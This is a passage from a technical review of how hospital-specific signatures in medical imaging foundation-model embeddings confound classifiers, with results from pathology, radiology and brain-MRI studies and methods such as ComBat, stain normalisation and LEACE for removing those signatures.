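
g(V) = (a(V) − a(0)) / (a(0) − chance).

For the two classifiers above, g is −100% and −35%. The final score, normalised integrated performance degradation (nIPD), is the area under g from V = 0 to V = 1. If above-chance accuracy fell linearly to zero over that range, the score would be −50%.

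Grisi and colleagues ran the test on whole prostate biopsies with Prov-GigaPath's slide encoder. On biopsies from a new source, the classifier's accuracy was only 54.8% even with balanced training. The average performance drop of 1.2% looked harmless, but the normalised loss was 10.7%. On biopsies from the original hospitals, the normalised loss was 24.5% for Prov-GigaPath, 18.9% for TITAN, 7.8% for PRISM and 6.5% for MOOZY.

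Because nIPD is an average over the whole range, it also doesn't show where the loss occurs. With the biopsy test's 11 evenly spaced levels, a classifier that lost no performance up to V = 0.9 and all of it at V = 1 would score only −5%, better than any of these four encoders on the original hospitals' biopsies. That score would be a fair summary for someone whose own data are moderately correlated, but badly misleading for someone whose cases and controls come from separate hospitals.

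### Whether embedding margins predict the loss

Training dozens of classifiers for every encoder takes time and many labelled samples. Grisi and colleagues therefore checked whether CRoMa, their margin that compares distances to same-diagnosis and same-hospital patches, predicts which encoders will lose most. Across the 20 encoders, they calculated the rank correlation of normalised loss with median margin and with the robustness index, using positive values to mean that higher scores go with smaller losses.

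| Dataset | Margin, in domain | Index, in domain | Margin, out of domain | Index, out of domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| TCGA 4×4 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Tolkach-ESCA | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

The margin predicts the in-domain ranking very well. On Camelyon and TCGA 4×4, Grisi and colleagues calculated the margins on the same patches they used for the in-domain test, which could inflate the correlation. But on Tolkach-ESCA the two sets of patches differed, and the correlation was just as high.

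The weaker correlations out of domain are expected, because the margin measures only how much the classifier relied on the old hospitals' signatures. Accuracy at a new hospital also depends on how well the classifier handles unfamiliar slides.

The margin has no clear advantage over the simpler index here, and on Tolkach-ESCA the index predicts the out-of-domain losses better. An even simpler nearest-neighbour probe for the hospital would probably do nearly as well, since it ranks encoders in almost the same order as both. These correlations between rankings can help someone choose between encoders, but they don't predict how many diagnoses a given encoder will get wrong. Among the four slide encoders, PRISM had by far the highest margin, but MOOZY lost slightly less.

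### From patches to whole slides

Pathologists diagnose slides and patients, and a network that pools thousands of patches might dilute the hospital's influence or concentrate it. Carretero and colleagues tested this with six frozen encoders and four tasks, each using slides from two centres:

- benign or malignant skin tumours;
- lymph nodes with or without cancer, from CAMELYON16;
- ductal or lobular breast cancer, from TCGA;
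- adenocarcinoma or squamous cell carcinoma of the lung, from TCGA.

Carretero and colleagues combined the patches in two ways. ABMIL learns a weight for each patch and takes a weighted average of the embeddings. TransMIL uses a transformer, which lets the patches influence one another before the network combines them. They trained both at V = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. For each level, they used ten random training sets in each of five data splits. They always tested on slides with no correlation between centre and diagnosis.

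Their summary score, the area under the Cramér's V curve (AUCC), is the average height of the balanced accuracy curve, with the two end points counting half as much as the points between them. A classifier with balanced accuracies of 90%, 90%, 85%, 70% and 50% at the five levels would score 0.25 × (45 + 90 + 85 + 70 + 25) = 78.75. The table gives the results for ABMIL without correction, with TransMIL's average in the last column.

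| Encoder | Skin | Lymph node | Breast | Lung | ABMIL average | TransMIL average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCH | 88.4 | 79.1 | 88.8 | 83.8 | 85.0 | 81.4 |
| KEEP | 82.0 | 54.8 | 85.7 | 83.4 | 76.5 | 78.8 |
| Virchow2 | 88.6 | 65.5 | 66.6 | 68.0 | 72.2 | 70.5 |
| UNI2-h | 87.6 | 63.6 | 67.2 | 69.1 | 71.9 | 70.3 |
| H-optimus-1 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 65.2 | 67.4 | 67.7 | 67.0 |
| Kaiko | 82.8 | 61.6 | 61.7 | 63.0 | 67.3 | 65.3 |

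Accuracy generally fell as the correlation rose, so pooling thousands of patches does not remove the problem. The two encoders trained on images and text, CONCH and KEEP, had the highest average accuracy, and on the breast cancer task they stayed accurate at high V. They also had the least hospital-driven embeddings by two measures that Carretero and colleagues calculated beforehand. Kaiko and H-optimus-1 had the most hospital-driven embeddings and the lowest average accuracy. This agrees with what Grisi and colleagues found for patches, although six encoders is a small sample.

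ABMIL did better than TransMIL for five of the six encoders, and its average lead across all six was 1.2 points. The largest gap was for CONCH on lymph nodes, 79.1 against 66.2. The choice of pooling network can therefore matter about as much as the choice of encoder.

AUCC has the opposite weakness to the average performance drop, because it rewards accuracy whether or not the classifier is stable. A classifier that ignored the hospital and scored 79% at every level would get an AUCC of 79, almost the same as the classifier in the example above whose accuracy collapsed. KEEP's AUCC of 54.8 on lymph nodes is just above chance, but a reader cannot tell from the score alone whether the classifier was misled by hospital differences or never learned to find the cancer.

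Some of the training sets were also very small. The breast task has only 39 lobular cancers, 18 from one centre and 21 from the other. At V = 1, every lobular cancer in the training set has to come from one centre, and because the training set size is fixed, this limits the size at the other levels too. Carretero and colleagues list this among the study's limitations.

### Why ComBat often made things worse

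Carretero and colleagues repeated all 48 combinations of encoder, pooling network and dataset with ComBat, a batch-correction method from gene-expression research. ComBat estimates how much each centre shifts and stretches each coordinate of the embedding, then reverses the change. AUCC fell in 34 of the 48 combinations and rose in 14, and the average change was −0.63 points.

The effect depended heavily on the dataset. Scores rose in nine of twelve combinations on lymph nodes, by up to 7.8 points for CONCH with TransMIL, but fell in eleven of twelve on breast cancer, by up to 8.5 points for KEEP with ABMIL.

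The losses probably occur because, when hospital and diagnosis are correlated, disease accounts for part of the difference between the hospitals' averages. If a biology coordinate averages +1 for cancer and −1 for normal tissue, the overall average for the 80/20 hospitals is 0.6 at hospital A and −0.6 at hospital B. Subtracting these averages moves cancers to 0.4 at A and 1.6 at B, creating a difference between identical tumours. When A has only cancers and B only normal samples, subtraction moves both groups' averages to zero and removes the disease signal completely.

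A correction that also accounts for the diagnosis can avoid this as long as the correlation is incomplete. At V = 1, every cancer sample comes from one hospital and every normal sample from the other, so no method can tell from the data alone which part of the difference is technical.

### How correlated real training data are

Researchers have trained models on data almost as confounded as a set with all the cancers from one hospital and all the healthy tissue from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, point out that many models published early in the COVID-19 pandemic had learned from positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another.

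DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt such a dataset from 408 positive images, gathered from scientific publications and websites, and over 112,000 negative images from one US hospital. Networks trained on it did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain. When they swapped the markers that show the left or right side of the body between a positive and a negative image, the prediction for each image shifted toward the label of the image its new marker came from.

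They also trained a logistic regression on features from a frozen network pretrained on everyday photographs, which is close to the usual set-up in pathology. The gap between familiar and new sources was no smaller, so freezing the encoder and using a simple classifier evidently did not help.

Partial confounding is more common. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% showed pneumonia by the study's labels, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. The study's counts give a V of about 0.49 for the pooled data. A model that ranked patients only by hospital had an AUROC of 0.861. A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test set, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai's patients alone and 0.733 on the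 NIH's.

Zech and colleagues then ran an early version of the controlled design. They built five cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%. They tested externally on X-rays from Indiana. The V and hospital-only columns below are calculated from the cohorts' published pneumonia rates.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | V | AUROC from hospital alone | Network, same hospitals | Network, Indiana |
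|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the correlation grew stronger, the network appeared to perform better on patients from the same two hospitals, but its performance in Indiana did not improve and probably got worse. The decline in Indiana is less certain than the table suggests, because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia and the confidence intervals overlap widely. The apparent gains at the original hospitals are clear, and they occurred at values of V that look small because pneumonia is rare. At a V of 0.22, the hospital alone predicts pneumonia better than the network trained on balanced data does.

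In pathology, the correlation varies a great deal between datasets. Howard and colleagues found that tumour stage differed significantly between the contributing hospitals in all six TCGA cancers they examined. For breast cancer, only two of the larger contributors submitted mostly patients whose disease had progressed within three years. By contrast, in the pairs of centres that Carretero and colleagues used, V is only 0.03 to 0.07 before any manipulation, so using the centre would do little to help a classifier trained on the unaltered slides.

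A correlation also does less harm if the classifier cannot easily detect the correlated factor. *SpurBreast* (2025) describes breast MRI datasets in which different factors are correlated with the label. When the factor was the scanner's field strength, networks were almost perfect in training and validation, but their accuracy fell to about 50% on the test set. When it was ethnicity, menopausal status or type of surgery, accuracy fell much less.

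The controlled experiments therefore measure susceptibility, and the harm in practice depends on where a real cohort falls on the curve. A team can calculate V for its own training data and look up the loss at that level, which is more useful than a score averaged over the whole range. Small cohorts with many contributors call for caution, because correlations also arise by chance. If 100 slides come from 20 hospitals and the diagnosis is unrelated to the hospital, χ² still averages about 19, giving a V of about 0.44. A classifier may learn from this correlation even though it arose by chance.

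## Accuracy at hospitals not seen in training

Developers usually support claims of robustness with a simpler test than those described so far. They train a classifier on a foundation model's embeddings, apply it to patients from other hospitals, and find that it is more accurate than an older network. This is good evidence that the foundation model is more accurate on average. But accuracy can rise because the model represents disease better, even if it hasn't discarded any information about the hospital. In the two-coordinate example, a stronger biology coordinate raised accuracy from 84% to 98% while the site coordinate stayed the same.

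### Average gains and gaps between hospitals

Suppose a team replaces an older model with a pretrained encoder and tests both at two hospitals of equal size.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 88% | 78% | 83% | 10 points |
| Pretrained encoder | 97% | 87% | 92% | 10 points |

Mean accuracy rises by nine points, but the gap between hospitals A and B stays at ten points. The ratio of their error rates increases. The older model made 22 errors per 100 patients at B and 12 at A, a ratio of 1.8, while the new one makes 13 and 3, a ratio of 4.3. A paper that reported only the mean would leave out both the unchanged gap and the higher ratio.

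A fuller report gives the accuracy at each hospital, the accuracy at the worst one, and the gap. It also needs calibration for each hospital, because errors in opposite directions cancel when the patients are pooled. For example, a model might give an 80% probability of cancer to equal numbers of patients at two hospitals. If 90% of those patients have cancer at hospital A but only 70% at hospital B, the pooled rate is 80% and the model looks perfectly calibrated.

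A ten-point accuracy gap between hospitals A and B could remain without any batch effect if B treats tumours that are harder to diagnose. Equal accuracy does not rule out a batch effect either, because the classifier may make different errors at each hospital. With equal numbers of cancer and normal samples, a classifier that correctly identifies 98% of cancers and 82% of normal samples at A, but 82% of cancers and 98% of normal samples at B, is 90% accurate at both.

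### Keeping a hospital out of the training data

In external validation, researchers train a classifier on one collection and test it on patients from hospitals outside that collection. In leave-one-site-out testing, they hold out each hospital in turn. With five hospitals, they train five classifiers, each on four hospitals, and test each classifier on the hospital left out. This gives a result for every hospital, so readers can see the worst one.

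Holding out one hospital at a time is awkward in a collection like TCGA, where many contributors supplied only a few patients. Howard and colleagues therefore divided the hospitals into three groups, trained on two and tested on the third. A random grouping may put most of the positive cases in one group. Suppose four hospitals supply 100 patients each, of whom 40, 10, 25 and 25 have a certain mutation. Pairing the first hospital with the second gives two groups with 50 positives each, but pairing it with the third gives 65 and 35. Howard and colleagues used quadratic programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the most even grouping. The resulting groups matched the balance of an ordinary split perfectly for 32 of 58 characteristics. They were badly unbalanced for seven, all in colorectal cancer, where few hospitals contributed.

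With an ordinary random split, a classifier can raise its test accuracy by learning the hospitals' signatures. Howard and colleagues looked for this effect in breast cancer slides from the University of Chicago, the only contributor where most patients had African ancestry. Classifiers trained with the random split wrongly assigned African ancestry to the hospital's patients of European ancestry more often than classifiers trained without its slides. Only three of the 20 patients had European ancestry, so the result illustrates the effect but can't reliably measure its size.

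Microsatellite instability (a defect in DNA repair) and mutations in the gene BRAF remained detectable in colorectal cancer under the stricter split, and earlier models for both have also held up in external cohorts. The split can therefore screen out findings that are unlikely to hold up in a real external test. It cannot detect peculiarities that all of TCGA's slides share, and it may discard a true association that exists at only one hospital.

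Passing either test does not remove the signature. Howard and colleagues warn that a model may perform well in external validation and still retain biases it learned from institutions' staining. A new hospital does not have the training hospitals' exact signatures, so a classifier's reliance on them may show up there as a few odd errors, or not at all.

### Nineteen encoders on outside cohorts

The broadest external comparison in pathology is *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly-supervised computational pathology*, by Neidlinger, El Nahhas and colleagues (2024). They trained classifiers on TCGA slides and tested them on cohorts not used to train the encoders. The benchmark covers 19 encoders, 13 cohorts, 6,818 patients and 31 tasks in lung, colorectal, stomach and breast cancer.

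Averaged over all tasks, CONCH and Virchow2 had the highest AUROC (0.71) and PLIP the lowest (0.64). AUROC varied more by kind of task than by encoder. The best average was 0.77 for features that pathologists can see, 0.73 for molecular markers and 0.63 for patients' outcomes. Encoders pretrained on larger or more varied collections tended to do better, but most of these correlations were not statistically significant.

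These averages do not measure whether differences between hospitals shrank, and they are not closely related to the strength of the hospital signature. Hibou-L had the lowest margin of the 20 pathology encoders that Grisi and colleagues tested on Camelyon, but its average AUROC here was 0.67, the same as Virchow's and 0.01 below UNI's. The two studies used different tasks and tissues, but an encoder whose distances depend mostly on the hospital can evidently still reach an ordinary AUROC on external data.

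Outside cohorts also have their own technical traces. Neidlinger and colleagues found pen marks on 90% of sampled slides from one German cohort and 22% of those from Bern. Classifiers built on several encoders, including UNI and Virchow, sometimes gave these marks high weight. The marks were equally common in all classes, so they did not distort the overall results. If pathologists had mainly marked tumours with a certain mutation, the marks could have raised the classifiers' scores on these cohorts.

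### Simulated stains and scanners

Real cohorts differ in many ways at once, so some researchers alter the images directly. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) applied eleven kinds of change, including noise, compression, blur, rotation and altered stain, to patches from four datasets. They compared twelve frozen pathology encoders with two ResNets, each with a linear classifier on top. For each kind of change at each permitted strength, they searched for the version that most reduced the classifier's performance.

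The Perturbation Performance Index is the average AUROC across the range of perturbation strengths. Noise, brightness and compression lowered performance most, with index values of about 0.4 to 0.6. Stain changes gave values of about 0.6 to 0.75, and blur, rotation, cropping and zoom gave about 0.8 to 1.0. The pathology encoders generally beat the ResNets, but performance stopped improving with size at around 300 to 600 million parameters. Encoders with over a billion parameters did no better and sometimes did worse.

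Because the index is an average, it mixes accuracy with stability. A classifier whose accuracy stays at 0.80 scores 0.80, and so does one whose accuracy falls steadily from 1.0 to 0.6. This may help explain why Phikon-v2 ranked among the most robust encoders here, although it had one of the strongest hospital signatures on Camelyon and often failed to match rescanned slides.

Yajnik and colleagues also sorted each class into five clusters of similar patches and tested on clusters absent from training. Average AUROC fell by 0.02 on one dataset and by 0.23 on another. Large and mid-sized encoders such as Virchow2 and UNI2 lost about 0.07 across the datasets, while some older encoders and ResNets lost up to 0.36. The clusters stand in for hospitals, but they may separate kinds of tissue instead. In the dataset with the largest fall, the ordinary split also had some patients in both the training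 and test sets, so part of the fall comes from removing that advantage.

*Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* shows that accuracy on simulated centres may not carry over to real ones. The study recoloured a single public collection to imitate five centres and held out each one in turn. A classifier on a frozen pathology encoder reached an average AUROC of 92.3%. The study then tested its trained models on images from 150 patients at other institutions, taken at a different magnification, and every method fell to chance. It attributes the failure to the scale of the images rather than the stain, and the simulated centres had differed only in stain.

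### New patients at the same hospital

Accuracy can fall even when the hospital stays the same. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* uses nine prostate biopsies from nine patients, all from Radboud. A nearest-neighbour classifier labelled each patch as benign or as one of the Gleason patterns, which describe how abnormal the glands look. The distinction between patterns 3 and 4 often decides whether a patient is treated or only monitored. The classifier was trained on 80% of a slide's patches and tested on the rest, then in a separate test trained on eight slides and tested on the ninth.

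| Encoder | Accuracy within a slide | Accuracy on a new slide | Gap (points) | Slide identified from patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HistoEncoder | 79.6% | 59.7% | 19.9 | 90.3% |
| UNI | 76.7% | 51.9% | 24.8 | 84.6% |
| Virchow | 71.5% | 50.8% | 20.7 | 80.7% |
| Phikon | 74.6% | 47.7% | 26.9 | 84.6% |
| UNI2 | 71.5% | 47.6% | 23.9 | 85.0% |
| Virchow2 | 71.8% | 47.2% | 24.6 | 81.0% |
| Phikon-v2 | 72.2% | 47.2% | 25.0 | 85.0% |

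The study interprets a larger gap as a stronger influence of the individual slide. But the mix of patterns also varies greatly between slides, and a classifier trained on part of a slide can learn that slide's mix. Based on the published patch counts, guessing each slide's most common class would be right 55% of the time on average, while always guessing pattern 4, the most common class overall, would be right 46% of the time. About nine points of the gap could therefore arise without any technical signature. Accuracy on new slides also looks poor, since four of the seven encoders scored less than two points above 46%.

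HistoEncoder, which was pretrained on prostate tissue, had both the strongest slide signature and the best accuracy on new slides. Results from nine slides prove little in general, but in this test, choosing the encoder with the weakest signature would have meant missing the most accurate one.

### Blood cells and confident mistakes

A classifier can be very accurate on the dataset it was trained on and much less accurate on others. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) used features from 15 frozen encoders to train linear classifiers to recognise five types of white blood cell. They trained the classifiers on one dataset and tested them on three others, scoring them by macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each cell type. The F1 score for a type is high only if the classifier finds most cells of that type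 and is usually right when it predicts that type.

All 15 encoders had a macro-F1 of at least 0.98 on the original dataset, but their scores fell by 34 to 72% on the other datasets. The table shows five of the encoders and a small network that the researchers trained from scratch. Each mean is the average of the three outside scores.

| Model | Original dataset | Matek | MLL23 | Raabin | Mean of the three |
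|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedDino (blood cells) | 0.994 | 0.544 | 0.704 | 0.450 | 0.57 |
| DINOv2-B (photographs) | 0.991 | 0.595 | 0.650 | 0.444 | 0.56 |
| DinoBloom-L (blood cells) | 0.997 | 0.648 | 0.552 | 0.385 | 0.53 |
| Lunit-DINO (pathology) | 0.995 | 0.409 | 0.609 | 0.288 | 0.44 |
| Phikon (pathology) | 0.995 | 0.448 | 0.410 | 0.265 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-18 (from scratch) | 0.908 | 0.584 | 0.255 | 0.096 | 0.31 |

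Every encoder in the table has a higher mean score than the ResNet-18, but on Matek the ResNet-18 scored higher than ten of the 15 encoders. A laboratory like Matek's that switched from the ResNet-18 to Phikon would see its score fall from 0.58 to 0.45.

Scores on the original dataset were also a poor guide to choosing an encoder. DinoBloom-L ranked first there but tenth on MLL23. Sharma and Tapadiva found that DinoBloom was stable when they altered the stain artificially, but two of its versions misclassified most lymphocytes as neutrophils on real images from another scanner.

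The classifiers' confidence did not fall with their accuracy. Expected calibration error, the average difference between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right, was 0.004 on the original dataset and 0.35 on the others. An error of 0.35 would result, for example, if predictions made with 95% confidence were right only 60% of the time. Temperature scaling, which multiplies all of a classifier's log-odds by one constant, barely helped when the researchers chose the constant on the original data. Choosing it with labelled cells from the new dataset reduced the error to 0.07. Benchmarks such as *THUNDER* (Marza, Fillioux and colleagues, 2025), which covers 23 encoders trained on pathology slides or natural images, now measure calibration. However, good calibration on a dataset's usual test split may be a poor guide to calibration on data from another laboratory.

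DinoBloom's pretraining included all three outside datasets, so its scores on them do not measure performance on entirely new data. Sharma and Tapadiva had to split the original dataset by image because the public datasets do not consistently identify patients. This split may have inflated the near-perfect scores.

### Chest X-rays and CT scans

Radiologists encountered this problem before foundation models existed. Zech and colleagues trained networks that used the difference in pneumonia rates between two hospitals, and they also tested each network in Indiana.

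| Training data | AUROC on new patients from the same source | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had the largest drop in AUROC in Indiana, because the hospitals' different pneumonia rates had inflated its original score of 0.931. It still had the highest AUROC in Indiana, although the confidence intervals overlap and it had more training data than the other networks. The result illustrates how a model can use differences between hospitals to make its predictions and still be the best available choice for a new hospital.

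Calibration transferred less well than ranking. A calibration slope of 1 means that the actual risk rises in step with the predicted risk. When Zech and colleagues applied the Mount Sinai network to NIH patients, the slope was 0.047, and when they applied the NIH network to Mount Sinai patients, it was 10.4. The AUROC was around 0.7 both times, but a doctor who read the outputs as probabilities would have been badly misled.

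Recent encoders can transfer better, sometimes with only a small loss. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) tested models that started from DINOv3, an encoder pretrained on photographs. The models were trained on over 150,000 X-rays from one collection and tested on two others, using seven labels. The smallest drop in score was from 79.3 to 78.3, and DINOv3 kept its advantage over other starting points outside the training collection.

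When accuracy does fall, the embedding may still contain the information a classifier needs. In *DALE-CT* (2026), chest CT classifiers did poorly when applied directly to scans from another hospital. Training new classifiers on that hospital's scans, with the encoders frozen, recovered much of the loss. The embeddings still contained information about the disease, but the old classifiers' rules no longer suited them. Local retraining is practical for a hospital with some labelled scans, but a good result afterwards is not evidence that the embedding is invariant.

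### Brain scans

The clearest evidence of what pretraining does to the signature comes from brain imaging, where one study included controls that most pathology studies lack. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (Rahbar, 2026) used MRI scans of 546 people from six sites to compare two pretrained encoders with an untrained copy that had random weights. Pretraining neither created the signature nor removed it. On a scale from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect, a probe identified the site with a score of 0.948 from the encoder pretrained on brain scans, 0.926 from the one pretrained on CT, and 0.956 from the untrained copy. A probe given only the raw scan, shrunk to 12 points along each side, scored 0.95.

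No encoder scored above 0.41 for age, sex or autism diagnosis. Rahbar also compared pretrained with random weights on these targets. Pretraining seemed to give a clear advantage in five of 30 comparisons on a single split of the data, but in only one when results were averaged over 50 splits, and the intervals for that one overlapped. These models predict the clinical targets so weakly that the comparison might miss a real benefit, but it shows how easily a single split can produce an apparent gain by chance.

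Adding hospitals does not reliably help either. *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (Tao, Baker and colleagues, 2026) covers two encoders for functional MRI, which records brain activity. In a collection of ADHD scans from nine sites, the best classifiers identified the site with 94% accuracy and the diagnosis with 71%. With embeddings from one of the encoders, SwiFT, diagnosis was 76.9% accurate within one site and 72.0% within another, but 60.8% when the researchers pooled the two. The percentages match test sets of about 26, 25 and 51 people, so the drop amounts to roughly seven more errors and could partly be chance.

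### Gaps between groups of patients

Average accuracy can hide differences between groups of patients as well as between hospitals. Mass General Brigham's *Researchers Reduce Bias in Pathology AI Algorithms Using Foundation Models* describes a 2024 study by Vaidya and colleagues, who compared results for white and Black patients. Conventional models were more accurate for white patients, by 3.7% in classifying breast cancers, 10.9% in classifying lung cancers and 16% in predicting a mutation in brain tumours. Standard corrections, such as giving more weight to under-represented patients in training, barely reduced these gaps. Foundation models narrowed them but did not eliminate them.

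In *Researchers Discover Bias in AI Models That Analyze Pathology Samples*, Caruso describes a later study, from December 2025, that tested four pathology models on 20 types of cancer. The models' accuracy differed by race, gender or age in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks. A change to the training procedure reduced these disparities by about 88%.

Kun-Hsing Yu, who led that study, told Caruso that the models extract demographic information from the slides and rely on it. A gap in accuracy can't establish this, because a model can also do worse for a group if it was trained on few such patients or if their disease takes different forms. In *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict demographics from embeddings of 1.3 million slides from 257,322 patients at Mount Sinai. The average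 AUROC across organs was 0.83 for sex, 0.73 for age group and 0.66 for self-reported race. Mount Sinai stains and scans its slides centrally, so differences between laboratories are a less likely explanation for these results than they would be in TCGA. Chen, Verma and colleagues caution that neither this result nor a gap in accuracy proves that a diagnostic model uses the information.

In radiology, *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) examined a chest X-ray encoder for differences by sex and race. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* later added a comparison with radiologists. Across five public datasets, a model trained on X-rays and text had larger gaps between groups than the radiologists did, and it missed disease more often in female, younger and Black patients. Its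 overall accuracy was expert-level, so the average again did not reveal these gaps.

Closing a fairness gap at one hospital may not close it at another. In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Haoran Zhang, a lead researcher on the study, advises hospitals to test any outside model on their own patients because the developer's fairness results may not transfer.

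### When better accuracy may be enough

For many users, a readable signature is a secondary concern. In the example with two hospitals, the new model makes nine fewer errors per 100 patients at both. The gap between the hospitals has not closed, but Hospital B would still gain nothing by keeping the older model or by waiting for an encoder that cannot tell A from B. Testing the model on B's own patients shows how accurate it is there, while a probe for the hospital detects only a possible cause of error. Results from HistoEncoder and Zech's pooled network suggest that rejecting a model for its signature can mean rejecting the most accurate one.

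This argument depends on accuracy improving at every site. A higher mean doesn't guarantee that, as Phikon's result on Matek shows. The argument also depends on conditions staying as they were during the test. If a hospital validates a model locally and then replaces its scanner, the validation may no longer apply, as the paired scans showed.

The signature matters more to people who work across hospitals. A clinical trial that applies one risk threshold at 20 centres needs a given score to mean the same risk at each, and good accuracy at every centre does not ensure that. A developer who trains a new classifier on a published encoder also cannot rely on external results from someone else's classifier, because the hospital may have predicted the label much less well in that classifier's training data.

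## Attempts to remove the signature from pretrained models

Developers who build on a published encoder can try to remove the hospital signature before they train a classifier. Some methods alter the image, some alter the embedding, and others retrain part of the encoder. Each attempt also tests whether the signature can be separated from the biology in the embedding. If a method removes the signature and performance on every biological test stays the same, the two were separable, at least for the biology tested. If performance on those tests also drops, either the two were entangled or the method was too crude to separate them.

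### Recolouring the image

Stain normalisation recolours every patch to match a reference. Reinhard's method, from 2001, converts the patch to a colour space with one brightness channel and two colour channels. It then shifts and stretches each channel so that its mean and standard deviation match the reference's. Macenko's method, from 2009, converts the pixels to a logarithmic scale, on which the effects of the two stains, haematoxylin and eosin, add up. It then estimates the colour of each stain and how much of it every pixel contains, and redraws the patch using the reference's stain colours.

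Kömen and colleagues applied both methods in their 2024 comparison of nine encoders, using the average colours of 500 lung cancer patches as the reference. For most encoders, a linear probe trained on the recoloured patches still identified the hospital with over 80% accuracy on the five TCGA sources and over 97% on CAMELYON16. The two distance-based probes lost more accuracy than the linear one. The researchers infer that normalisation removes the most prominent parts of the signature but leaves subtler parts that a linear probe can still detect.

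They also repeated their confounded training experiment on the recoloured patches. Tumour accuracy improved, especially at the two highest levels of correlation, but it stayed far below accuracy with balanced training. When each hospital supplied only one class, accuracy remained below chance, so the classifiers were still using the hospital as a stand-in for the diagnosis.

Normalisation largely preserves differences in section thickness, sharpness and compression. It can also remove real information. A tumour with crowded nuclei looks bluer than the tissue around it, and matching patches of both to the same average colour erases part of that difference.

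Zhang, Hoadley and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation*, propose a more drastic change. Their model describes a patch in words, then computes the embedding from that description. This probably removes a slight colour cast, but it also removes any tissue feature that the description leaves out.

### Shifting and rescaling the embedding

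ComBat corrects each coordinate of the embedding separately. It models the value z for a sample from hospital h as

z = α + βx + γₕ + δₕε.

Here α is the coordinate's overall average, βx is the effect of any known biology x, such as the diagnosis, and ε is the remaining variation. The hospital contributes a shift γₕ and a stretch δₕ. ComBat estimates all of these and then computes the corrected value

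z* = α + βx + (z − α − βx − γₕ)/δₕ.

Suppose a coordinate averages 0 overall but 3 at hospital A, where its values are twice as spread out, and the model includes no biological variables. A value of 5 from hospital A becomes (5 − 3)/2 = 1. Estimates from a hospital with few samples are unreliable, so ComBat pulls each hospital's estimated shifts and stretches towards that hospital's typical values across all coordinates.

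Including the diagnosis as x protects the disease signal while ComBat estimates the shifts. If the hospital only shifts the values, x cancels out of the correction, so a new patient's data can be corrected without a diagnosis. If the hospital also stretches the values, the formula requires the diagnosis that the classifier is supposed to predict. Leaving x out avoids this problem but loses disease signal, which probably lowered the scores in 34 of the 48 combinations that Carretero and colleagues tested.

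Correcting one coordinate at a time also misses differences in how coordinates vary together. Suppose two coordinates each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 at both hospitals, but their correlation is 0.9 at hospital A and −0.9 at hospital B. ComBat leaves both coordinates unchanged, yet guessing A when the two values have the same sign and B otherwise identifies the hospital 86% of the time.

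### Erasing the direction that separates hospitals

Concept erasure aims to remove one attribute from an embedding while changing everything else as little as possible. LEACE, a widely used version, relies on a simple fact about two groups: no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at the group if, and only if, the groups have the same mean embedding. LEACE makes the means equal with the smallest average squared change to the embeddings:

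E′ = E − Σ^½ P Σ^−½ (E − μ).

In this formula, μ is the mean of the embeddings E and Σ is their covariance matrix. Multiplying by Σ^−½ rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction. P picks out the one direction in which the two hospitals' means then differ, and Σ^½ reverses the rescaling.

Kömen and colleagues found hospital information in many principal components. Removing one direction can still erase the difference between two hospitals' mean embeddings, because that difference is a single direction however many components it spans. With five hospitals, at most four directions need to be removed. Differences in the spread or shape of the hospitals' embeddings survive the erasure, and a nonlinear probe may find them. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), which applies LEACE to chest X-ray encoders, notes that LEACE's guarantee covers linear classifiers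 on the data used to fit the method. The guarantee does not automatically extend to new patients.

Erasure of this kind has a more basic problem when the hospital is correlated with the diagnosis. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that it must then either destroy the linear signal for the diagnosis or leave the hospital linearly detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The reasoning is the same as in the earlier proof about marginal and conditional independence, but applied to means instead of whole distributions. When cancer is more common at one hospital, the hospitals' means can match both overall and within each diagnosis only if cancer and normal samples have the same mean, in which case no linear classifier can detect the cancer.

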